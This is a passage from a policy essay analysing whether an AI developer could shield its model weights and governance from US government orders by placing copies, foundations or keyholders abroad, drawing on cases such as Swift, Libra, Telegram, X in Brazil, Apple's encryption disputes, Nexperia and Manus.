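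A slower move is harder to rule out. Over several years a company could build its new data centres abroad, hire there and let its American sites age. Individual researchers can also leave, as many already have for foreign rivals. Woodruff accepts this, but doubts that what they know would be enough to compete. He expects officials to notice a gradual move and object to that too. This prediction is the weaker part of his case, because each new data centre looks like ordinary business, and the government would have to decide when the company had built too many. The company would still depend on chips that the United States controls.

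He also thinks choosing an allied country wouldn't help much. The United States could prosecute the company's leaders and cut the company off from particular American services without sanctioning the ally, and it has pressed allies before over chip exports and trade with Iran.

The June order supports the essay's conclusion, though the essay doesn't discuss it. Anthropic wasn't trying to leave the country, yet one letter about two models cut off all their foreign customers. Officials didn't have to declare an emergency or freeze a bank account.

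### Austria's invitation

On June 28, while Fable was still offline, Austria proposed that the European Union host Anthropic. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, suggesting that they "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He didn't explain how this could be done, and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic didn't immediately comment. Lutnick withdrew the controls two days after the proposal.

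Europe could provide some of what Proell offered, including a large market and public money, which would matter to a company that had lost American contracts. But his letter didn't mention chips, and Europe can't supply enough advanced ones without American technology. His timing was also bad, because under the order then in force, sending Fable's weights to Vienna would have required a licence from the department that had just cut Austria off.

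A smaller version of this plan might work better. Anthropic could have put a copy of a model in Europe months earlier, when no licence was needed, and stayed an American company.

### A copy placed abroad before any dispute

Suppose the example company sends its current model to Tokyo in 2026, with chips to run it, and the United States restricts the model by letter a year later. The letter doesn't make the original export unlawful. But the June order also covered transfers within a foreign country and use by foreigners anywhere. If the company runs the Tokyo site itself, it has to stop serving Japanese customers or face prosecution at home, just as it would if the servers were in Virginia.

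The copy could stay in service only if an independent Japanese company was already running it as a trustee. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, so the Japanese operator might have some time before the Commerce Department sent it a letter too. If the operator kept running the copy after that, the department could put the company on a blacklist that stops suppliers from sending it American technology.

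The operator's existing chips would still work. Even if a tenth of them failed every year and nobody replaced them, 73% would be running after three years. The model would probably be out of date within a year, and the operator would get no fixes from the developer when someone found a new way around the safeguards.

The company would also have a second site for thieves to attack. Invented figures show how this risk compares with the benefit. Suppose the company earns $10 billion a year and serves a fifth of its business, $2 billion, from Tokyo. Each year there is a 10% chance of an American shutdown order, and the Tokyo site adds a 2% chance that someone steals the weights, which would cost the company $10 billion. The site therefore adds an expected loss from theft of $200 million a year.

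If a shutdown lasts nineteen days, as it did in June, keeping the Tokyo copy in service saves about $104 million of revenue. With a 10% annual chance of such a shutdown, the copy saves an average of $10 million a year, a twentieth of the expected loss from theft. If the shutdown lasts for the whole year in which the model is worth selling, the copy saves $2 billion, or $200 million a year on average, and the company breaks even. These estimates exclude any American penalties and assume that the company receives the money, which it may not if an independent operator is defying American law.

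An encrypted copy with no chips attached costs far less and adds little risk of theft. The company couldn't use it to serve anyone during a shutdown, but would still have the model afterward. If the American government ordered the company to delete a model, or seized the servers that held it, the file in Tokyo would still exist, and the keyholders could open it once an American court or a new administration allowed them to. Such a copy would have made no difference in June 2026, because nobody had tried to take or destroy the weights. Anthropic still had them but wasn't allowed to let foreigners use them.

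## Placing boards, trusts and headquarters in another country

A company that can't easily move its chips or weights abroad might move its governing body instead, since appointing a director who lives in Geneva doesn't require an export licence. It could seat its board abroad, let a foreign foundation choose the directors, or register its parent company in another country. These steps are fairly cheap, but they protect the company only if the people who receive an American order need the foreign body's help to obey it, which is usually not the case.

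### What a foreign foundation could do

Suppose the example company sets up a foundation in Zurich and issues it one special share. The share lets the foundation appoint and remove most of the directors. Under its charter, the company may not sell its weights or loosen its usage restrictions without the foundation's written consent. The foundation also receives regular reports and can sue if the company breaks these rules.

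The consent right is most useful when the government wants an agreement. In February 2026 Hegseth wanted Anthropic to sign a contract without its two restrictions. If the example company faced the same demand, its chief executive could truthfully say that she had no authority to sign without Zurich's consent, so threatening her would achieve less.

A US injunction against a company takes effect without its board's approval, and it also binds the officers and employees who know about it. An engineer in Virginia can copy the weights onto a government disk without a board vote in Zurich, and a judge can hold her in contempt if she refuses because the company's charter requires that vote. The charter is a private agreement among the company's owners, and federal law overrides it.

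The foundation could dismiss directors who comply, but their replacements would have the same duties. Delaware law doesn't let directors knowingly make a company break the law, even to make a profit or serve its mission. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, a Delaware judge wrote that the state does not charter lawbreakers. Directors can still appeal, ask for a delay or argue that an order is invalid. But if they vote to defy a final order, shareholders can sue them personally, and the company can't excuse them from damages for a knowing violation. A director in Geneva accepts the authority of Delaware's courts over such suits by taking the job.

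Giving the special share to a foreign holder doesn't really move it out of the United States either, because Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever their owner lives. Porcaro suggests that the government might take over Anthropic by seizing its two special shares, and this would work about as well if their holder were in Zurich.

The foundation might also be among the last to hear of a secret order. A company under a secrecy order can usually tell its lawyers and the people whose help it needs to comply, and it wouldn't need the foundation's help.

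If the foundation did find out, it could sue in Delaware or Zurich, but it couldn't use the First Amendment retaliation argument that Anthropic won with before Judge Lin. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The company could still sue over retaliation for its own speech, but the foundation probably couldn't sue over retaliation for what its trustees had said in Zurich.

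### Swift and the server in Virginia

Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks but not the money itself, is a much more favorable test of the idea because it was never an American company. European and American banks founded it in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London (Farrell and Newman, 2019, *Weaponized Interdependence*). By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

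Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub like this. The state can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States has done both with Swift.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked Swift for access to its records. Swift replied that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks. That answer worked for most of the decade.

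After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the U.S. Treasury served subpoenas on Swift's operating centre in Virginia. Swift stored a full copy of every message for 124 days at each of two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, so the subpoenas could reach a payment between two European banks as easily as a payment to New York. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, reported in *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) that Swift had complied with 64 of the subpoenas by November 2006.

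Swift (2006) maintained that it had "no option under US law but to comply", since the Treasury had served its American branch, which wasn't a separate company. Under the conditions Swift negotiated, the Treasury received the data in a separate system, could search it only for terrorism investigations, and had to let someone monitor its searches in real time. Swift's lawyers had advised that a court challenge would probably fail, and Swift argued that the Treasury would then have got the data without these limits. This is a reasonable defence, but it also shows that a Belgian headquarters gave Swift little bargaining power.

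The Article 29 Working Party found that Swift's headquarters had made the critical decisions about the transfers to the Americans. But it didn't inform Europe's privacy regulators, and the public learned of the programme from newspapers in June 2006, more than four years after it began. A foreign board can't be relied on to disclose a government's demands if its members think silence is safer. Belgium's privacy commission called the transfers a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European data protection principles, but in December 2008 it concluded that Swift complied with Belgian law, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*.

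### A new network and a treaty

Swift then redesigned its network at a cost of €150 million, partly for privacy and partly to add capacity and lower running costs. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* announced that the company would open a new operating centre in Switzerland and divide its customers into a European and a Trans-Atlantic zone. Since January 2010, messages between two banks in the European zone have stayed in Europe. Messages between the zones still go to all three centres, as Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, so a payment from Paris to New York leaves a copy in the United States.

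After the change, a subpoena for data stored in Virginia no longer covered a great deal of Swift's data. The Treasury might have used the control test to demand that data, since Swift's American branch and its Belgian headquarters were the same company, but that would have meant a dispute with Europe over privacy law. The United States negotiated with the European Union instead. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement, and a revised one took effect on August 1, 2010.

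The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010) sets out how the US Treasury obtains Swift data stored in the EU. The Treasury serves an order on Swift in the United States, under American law, and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request explains why the data is necessary and is as narrow as possible. Once Europol confirms this, the order is legally binding in Europe too, and Swift must send the data.

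The agreement excludes data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the EU's system for ordinary euro transfers. Treasury analysts need existing evidence of a link to terrorism before they search for anyone, and they must delete unused data within five years. Independent overseers, including one chosen by the European Commission, can block searches. European police can ask the Treasury to run searches for them.

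The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives figures for this arrangement over the three years to November 2021. The Treasury made 33 requests, each covering four weeks. Europol took an average of two days to check a request and never needed to ask for more information. The overseers examined all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad.

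The low number of blocked searches could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The reviewers checked 20 searches and found nothing wrong. Europol has a stake in the programme it is judging, however, because it receives almost half of the leads.

Europe used the new network as leverage to get written limits and a way to enforce them. The agreement also resolved Swift's conflict between American and European law, because a company that follows the agreement's procedure is considered to have met Europe's rules on the transfer. But the American government still gets data from Europe every month, and its orders now have legal force there.

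An AI company could expect a similar bargain over its European customers' conversations if European governments cared enough to negotiate one. They would have much less reason to negotiate over the company's own weights. Swift was also better placed because its European centres could run without the American one, while the example company's foundation in Zurich would have no machines.

### Cutting off Iran's banks

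The new network did not protect Swift from orders to cut off particular customers. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused Swift of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee approved language that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift. In March the EU, which had its own concerns about Iran, banned financial messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and Swift disconnected them.

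Congress passed its own law that August. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may sanction anyone who knowingly provides such services to Iran's central bank and certain other Iranian banks. A company is exempt if its own country already requires it to cut those banks off and it has done so. Swift qualified as long as Europe and the United States agreed on cutting them off.

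Later events cast doubt on Farrell and Newman's suggestion that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition, because Swift was mainly in Europe. By 2018 Europe had lifted its ban as part of the nuclear deal with Iran. When President Trump left the deal, the United States told Swift to comply with American sanctions or risk becoming a target itself. The EU tried to use its blocking statute to stop Swift from complying, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

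Swift suspended some Iranian banks on November 5. It called the step "regrettable" and described itself as a "global and neutral service provider", Inquirer Business' *US sanctions* (2018) reported. Swift said it was acting to protect the financial system and didn't mention American sanctions.

Swift had a Belgian headquarters, two European operating centres and a European law in its favour. But it is a cooperative of banks, most of which need access to dollars, so American sanctions on Swift would have threatened its owners' businesses too. An AI company that depends on American chips, customers and investors would be under at least as much pressure, wherever its board was based.

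### RISC-V and Libra

Two other technology projects chose Switzerland for its neutrality, with very different results.

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Anyone can use it to design a chip without paying a licence fee. A Delaware nonprofit managed the standard, and some of its foreign members worried that American trade restrictions might shut them out. The nonprofit had faced no restrictions, but it moved to Switzerland to reassure those members and let them keep working together. It completed the move in March 2020 and became RISC-V International.

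The organisation behind RISC-V still depends on American companies and engineers, who must obey American export law wherever it is registered. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V with China. No such restriction seems to have followed, and companies around the world, including Chinese ones, have continued to develop the standard. The organisation's move to Switzerland probably helped keep these companies working together. But the standard was already public, and American export rules generally don't cover published information, so access to it would have been hard to restrict even without the move.

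Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra in June 2019. An association in Geneva was to govern it, so that neither Facebook nor any one country would seem to control it. Its 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, all of which had large American businesses. That October two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they stayed, regulators would look more closely at all their payment activities. PayPal had already left, and the other three companies left within days of the warning.

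The association applied for a Swiss licence, scaled back its plans and changed the currency's name to Diem. Its new chief executive, Stuart Levey, was a former senior Treasury official who had overseen the programme that searched Swift's data. In May 2021 the association withdrew the Swiss application, moved its main operations to Washington and planned to issue a dollar-backed coin through Silvergate, a Californian bank. The coin never launched, and in January 2022 the association sold its technology to Silvergate for nearly $200 million. Levey said it had become clear from talks with federal regulators that the project couldn't go ahead.

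A developer that keeps its weights secret is much more like Libra than RISC-V, because it needs suppliers and partners whom the US government can pressure separately. Publishing the weights brings a developer closer to RISC-V, but people everywhere then have copies, so moving the headquarters mainly protects the group working on the next version.

### Where AI companies' governing bodies are

The best-known governing bodies of American AI companies are all in the United States. Their main purpose is to stop investors from overriding a company's mission, and they don't need to be based abroad to do that.

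Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which means its trustees must serve a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. It began with five voting trustees. Their special stock is meant to let them choose most of the board, and it also entitles them to advance notice of certain important board actions. But a government order isn't a board action, so this right might not cover one.

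According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is meant to have trustees with no financial interest in the company. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that under the original terms a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. A government that wanted to weaken the trust might find it easier to persuade investors than to confront the trustees.

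OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has broader powers. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and it can remove them. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025, as Delaware News (2025) reported. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the business needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell a material part of its assets. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the interests of stockholders. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by critics of the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

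Both the foundation and the business are Delaware corporations with headquarters in California. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state, including to another country. The agreement doesn't give him a veto, but he supervises charitable assets in California, can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the move, and can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

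Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, a Delaware corporation based in California. An order to Alphabet could therefore cover anything Alphabet can instruct DeepMind's London staff to do.

### Moving the example company's trust to Zurich

Suppose the example company replaces its Delaware trust with the Zurich foundation, which has the same special share and consent rights. The table shows what the foundation could do about five kinds of pressure.

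| What the US government does | What the foundation can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the company to drop a usage restriction | Refuse consent | The restriction stays, and the company may lose contracts |
| Gets a court order for the weights | Press the directors to appeal | American staff hand over the file if the appeal fails |
| Orders the company to withdraw a model | Protest publicly or support a lawsuit | The service stops, at least until a court decides |
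| Secretly orders a change to a model | Nothing, until someone tells it | American engineers make the change |
| Seizes the special share | Demand compensation | The foundation loses its power over the board |

A Delaware trust could do nearly all of this too. The main advantage of putting the trust in Zurich is that American officials would find it harder to frighten the trustees. Like the Swiss keyholder, trustees with no ties to the United States could refuse consent without fearing an American jail. They could also speak publicly about an order if someone told them about it and no court with power over them had forbidden them to.

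The move would also give the government new grounds to object. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews transactions that give foreigners control of American businesses, and the president can block or reverse them. A right to appoint most of the board would probably count as control, even if the foundation had paid nothing for its share. When a company has classified contracts, the Pentagon often requires its foreign owners to leave sensitive decisions to American directors the Pentagon has approved. It could require the same here, which would give Americans control again over the decisions the company had moved to Zurich.

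Registering a Swiss parent company above the Delaware corporation would raise the same objections and would not move the engineers or the working copy of the weights. It would also draw scrutiny from tax authorities.

A foundation whose only asset is a share in a Delaware corporation has far less bargaining power than Swift's European centres gave Europe. The foundation would gain much more power if it owned something outside the United States that the company needed, or that could keep working without the company. It might pay the independent operator of a copy of the model in Tokyo, or employ researchers who could maintain an older model after the developer had to stop.

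## How each added country gains power over the company

A copy of the model in Tokyo or a research team in Zurich would give the foundation bargaining power, but would also be within reach of the Japanese or Swiss government. A host state can seize a data centre, freeze a bank account, arrest a keyholder or shut a company out of its market, and it may want the model as much as the home state does. Most of the evidence comes from messaging apps, social networks and phone makers, because few governments have yet tried to coerce an AI company in these ways.

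### Employees and founders

On March 1, 2016, police in São Paulo arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America. A judge in the state of Sergipe wanted messages from WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, for a drug-trafficking case. The judge had issued the order three times and begun to fine the company, according to CNN's *Judge orders Facebook VP to be released from Brazilian jail* (2016). WhatsApp answered that it encrypted messages and didn't store them, so it had nothing to hand over, according to PEN America's *Brazil*. Another judge released Dzodan the next day and called his detention "unlawful coercion", according to Naharnet's *Facebook Executive Released in Brazil after WhatsApp Data Access Row*. Two months later the first judge ordered phone companies to block WhatsApp throughout Brazil for 72 hours, but an appeal ended the block after about a day.

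The police got no messages because Dzodan couldn't produce them, but he was still jailed. A keyholder in London could likewise be jailed overnight, even after explaining clearly to the police that her share of the key can't unlock anything on its own.

Threats to staff worked much better in Russia, where the companies could do what the government wanted. Before the parliamentary election of September 2021, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny published an app that recommended candidates who might beat the ruling party. Russia's internet censor told Apple and Google to remove it on August 19 and threatened them with large fines on September 16, according to Meduza (2021). Bailiffs went to Google's Moscow office to collect earlier fines, and a senate committee summoned both companies, as Good Morning America reported. Apple and Google deleted the app on September 17, as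 the first voters reached the polls.

A threat to imprison Google's local employees, described to Fortune (2021) by a person close to the company, seems to have changed the companies' minds. Meduza, citing The New York Times, adds that officials named particular people. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow, then found her again at the hotel where the company had moved her. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but the head of a parliamentary committee had said publicly that staff could face criminal charges. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that the companies' fear for their employees may have been justified. That summer Russia had also passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open a local office, which gives officials local staff they can pressure.

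Telegram is closer to the example company than either of these, because it already disperses some of its operations. According to its website, it stores ordinary chats in data centres around the world under separate legal entities, and splits the decryption keys so that courts in several countries would have to order their release. On August 24, 2024, French police detained its founder, Pavel Durov, when his plane landed near Paris. Telegram is based in Dubai, but Durov is a French citizen and had travelled to France voluntarily. Prosecutors filed preliminary charges against him for allegedly allowing crime on the app, barred him from leaving the country and ordered him to report to the police twice a week, according to ABC News' *Telegram CEO Durov back in Dubai as France investigates criminal activity*.

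A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that if authorities made a valid legal request, it would give them the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. According to Telegram's own figures, the number of French requests it answered rose from fewer than ten a quarter to several hundred, although Durov said that little had really changed.

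Nothing suggests that France obtained anybody's messages, so the split keys may have worked. But they did not protect Pavel Durov, who sets Telegram's policies, from the French authorities. France let him make short trips to Dubai in 2025 and lifted the last restrictions that November, according to Bloomberg's *Telegram CEO’s French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025). France is still investigating him. In July 2026 a Paris court questioned him for more than six hours, his fourth session, and his lawyers said prosecutors had still produced no evidence against him, according to the Russian radio station Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*. That month Russia's security service issued a warrant for his arrest for complicity in terrorism, according to Le Figaro's *Дурова загнали в ловушку* (2026).

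The example company's chief executive would run a similar risk whenever she changed planes in London or Toronto. A company can keep its keys out of a country fairly easily, but its senior people will probably want to visit at some point.

### Bank accounts and customers

After cases like these, a company might decide to keep no staff in a difficult country. X, Elon Musk's social network, tried this in Brazil in 2024, after refusing an order from Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court to block accounts that he said spread disinformation. In August it withdrew its staff, saying de Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative (Michigan Public, 2024). He could no longer jail anyone at X, but Brazil requires such companies to have a legal representative in the country, and on August 30 he banned X because it no longer had one.

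X also owed fines and had little money left in Brazil, so de Moraes turned to Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. He froze Starlink's bank accounts, cars, real estate, boats and aircraft (Fortune, 2024). He also had the central bank stop Starlink from sending money abroad or receiving it. Starlink told the telecoms regulator that it wouldn't block X until he released its assets, but then blocked X, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*.

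JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reported that on September 11 de Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, from the two companies' bank accounts to the treasury. Almost 11 million reais of that came from Starlink, according to Al Jazeera's *Brazil top court unfreezes bank accounts of X, Starlink after $3m transfer*, so a separate company with different shareholders paid about 60% of the total. X then complied fully, blocking the user accounts, naming a representative and settling fines that a later article in Fortune (2024) put at about $5.2 million. The ban ended on October 8, after 39 days.

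The fines were small for a company of X's size, and losing the Brazilian market probably mattered more. If the example company earned 5% of its $10 billion revenue in a country, a 39-day ban there would cost it about $53 million, ten times what X paid in fines. A state's leverage therefore grows with the revenue the company earns there, even if the company has no office or server in the country.

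De Moraes could act against Starlink because Musk controlled both it and X. Some AI companies also belong to large groups, so a government that wanted something from Google DeepMind could threaten everything else that Alphabet owns in the country.

It is also becoming harder for a company to serve foreign customers without any presence abroad. The European Union's AI Act requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they put a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps documents and answers the regulator's questions. That is very different from being a hostage, but X's ban began with a vacancy in a similar job.

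### Encryption keys in China and Britain

Apple has gone furthest in moving encryption keys to satisfy a host state. A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 required companies to keep certain data in the country. In February 2018, Apple transferred mainland users' accounts on iCloud, its storage service, to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, and moved the keys from the United States to China. That company still operates the service and stores users' photos and documents in China, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

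American law restricted what Apple could give a foreign government, so Chinese police previously needed help from the American legal system to get the contents of an account. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had made the Guizhou company the legal owner of the data so that the police could send their demands there instead. Apple had reported giving the Chinese authorities no account contents in the years before the change, but it provided them in nine cases in the three years afterwards. The newspaper found no proof that officials had accessed the data directly, but the encryption keys were in buildings run by state employees.

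Apple made most of its phones in China and sold many of them there, so it could not easily refuse. An AI company with neither factories nor customers in China could have refused, but it might find that harder in a country where it had just spent several billion dollars on a data centre.

Britain asked Apple to stop offering Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the keys for most data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even when a court orders it to. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly issued Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Press reports said the notice covered users around the world, and Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* noted that a court filing supported this.

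*Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) recounts how Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025 instead of building a way into it. People who had already turned it on still have it, because Apple can't switch it off for them. Apple has told them they will eventually have to turn it off themselves, but as of late November 2026 it had set no deadline.

The US government objected strongly. President Trump compared the order to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. In September the Home Office issued another notice, which reportedly covered only British users. Two senior British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing Britain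 to withdraw it. Apple brought a new legal challenge in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

For nearly two years, the British government refused to confirm that it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases, confirmed that the notice exists. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the argument that admitting this would damage national security. They did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain the help it has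 given for several years.

The judgment also quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress about the secrecy rules. Apple had asked Britain for permission to discuss the matter with the American government, and Britain let it brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not Congress. The example company hopes that keyholders abroad will raise the alarm about American demands. But a host state can also decide whom an American company may tell about the host's own demands, as Britain did with Apple.

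Apple could satisfy the notice, at least in part, by withdrawing a feature, but a person holding a key share doesn't have that option. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, British police can require someone to disclose a key to data the police have lawfully obtained. Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case, and the police can forbid the person to tell anyone. The Act's definition of a key includes data that works only together with other keys, so the London keyholder's share would probably count.

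### Nexperia and Manus

A company with major operations in two rival states can end up with each state controlling a different part of it. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips in huge numbers for cars, phones and solar panels. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, but about 70% of its shipments used to come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

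In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War emergency law, to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. In a letter to parliament, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own. Zhang denies wrongdoing. The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports that in October an Amsterdam court suspended him, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. According to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the minister's order played no part in the court's later decision to keep such measures in place.

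China banned exports from the Dongguan plant, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, but the court's measures stayed in place. The United States had put Nexperia on a trade blacklist around the time the case began, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reported.

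The company's Dutch side then stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese side found other suppliers and restarted the plant. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and the court there froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain.

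On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court again acted to protect Nexperia from its owner, Wingtech, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech must withdraw the claims it filed in China in May and may not enforce an order it won there in November, or it will face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no force in China and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese order may be liable there, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A Nexperia manager in Dongguan may therefore be unable to do her job without violating either the Dutch ruling or the Chinese order.

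The dispute continues, and officials appointed by the Dutch court are asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The interim chief executive still thinks the two sides could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Wingtech's revenue has fallen 93% in a year.

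The two halves of Nexperia needed each other, because one side made wafers and the other turned them into finished chips. An AI company would divide less evenly. If Japan took over the Tokyo site in a dispute with Washington, it would get a working model and some chips, but the United States would keep the researchers who could build a better model. The Dutch intervention also shows that even a friendly, law-abiding government may step in when it thinks a valuable company is leaving, before the equipment has left the country.

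Manus left China, but the move did not put it beyond the Chinese government's power. The company makes an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, and its Chinese founders built the first version in China. In the summer of 2025, it moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its Chinese staff. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March news organisations reported that officials had summoned two of the founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. By then Meta had begun to absorb the company's staff and technology. Such a deal is hard to undo because engineers who have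 read the code still know what they learned from it.

Manus had shut its Chinese offices, but its founders were still Chinese citizens, and the government could call them to a meeting in Beijing. American executives who moved an AI company to Zurich would face the same problem. They might stay out of reach if they never went home, but the United States could still cancel their passports.

### When allied governments act together

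Dispersal protects a company less when the countries involved are allies, because a government that controls one part of the company can often easily get help with the others. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport because the United States wanted her extradited on fraud charges. Within days China detained two Canadians. Canada still kept Meng under court supervision for almost three years, until she reached a deal with American prosecutors and all three went home. A government that accepts that much trouble over an ally's arrest warrant would probably not resist the same ally to protect a foreign company's key share.

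Extradition usually requires conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, so an American judge couldn't have the Canadian keyholder extradited for civil contempt alone. Prosecutors would have to charge a crime such as obstruction of justice, and a Canadian court might well find that refusing to surrender a key share in Toronto wasn't a serious crime under Canadian law.

American agents may not need the keyholder herself. Suppose they seize the example company's encrypted file in Virginia along with the American share. They could send the file to London, where British police could use the 2000 Act to demand the British share if they had a valid purpose under British law. If Canadian authorities then obtained a third share, the file could be decrypted. Each government would have used its own law on a resident of its own country, and the company's lawyers would have to fight in three countries.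 In the earlier calculation, the chance of losing the weights rises from 0.9% to 10% if the three governments decide together.

The Five Eyes intelligence agencies can share what they have collected without going through a court or telling the company. For example, a British agency that found out where the Swiss keyholder kept her smart card could pass that on to its partners. A CLOUD Act agreement speeds up open cooperation between governments.

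Governments outside the Five Eyes also help Washington when the subject matters enough. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China after months of American lobbying, at some cost to their own manufacturers. Japan is more independent of the United States on intelligence than Britain is, but it has worked closely with Washington on advanced chips. The company should therefore look at how a country deals with Washington on AI and chips in particular.

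### When a second government helps

Other governments do sometimes help a company. Gabbard's intervention got Apple more than it had managed by itself, because Britain narrowed its worldwide demand to one that apparently covers only British users. American help largely ended once the White House had a resolution for its own citizens, and British users had to rely on Apple's lawyers.

In that case, a home state protected its own company from a host state. Such protection would help the example company if Britain or Japan made demands. But a company that spreads across countries to resist its home state needs a host state willing to defend it against that home state, which is much rarer. Europe failed to protect even Swift, a European company, in 2018.

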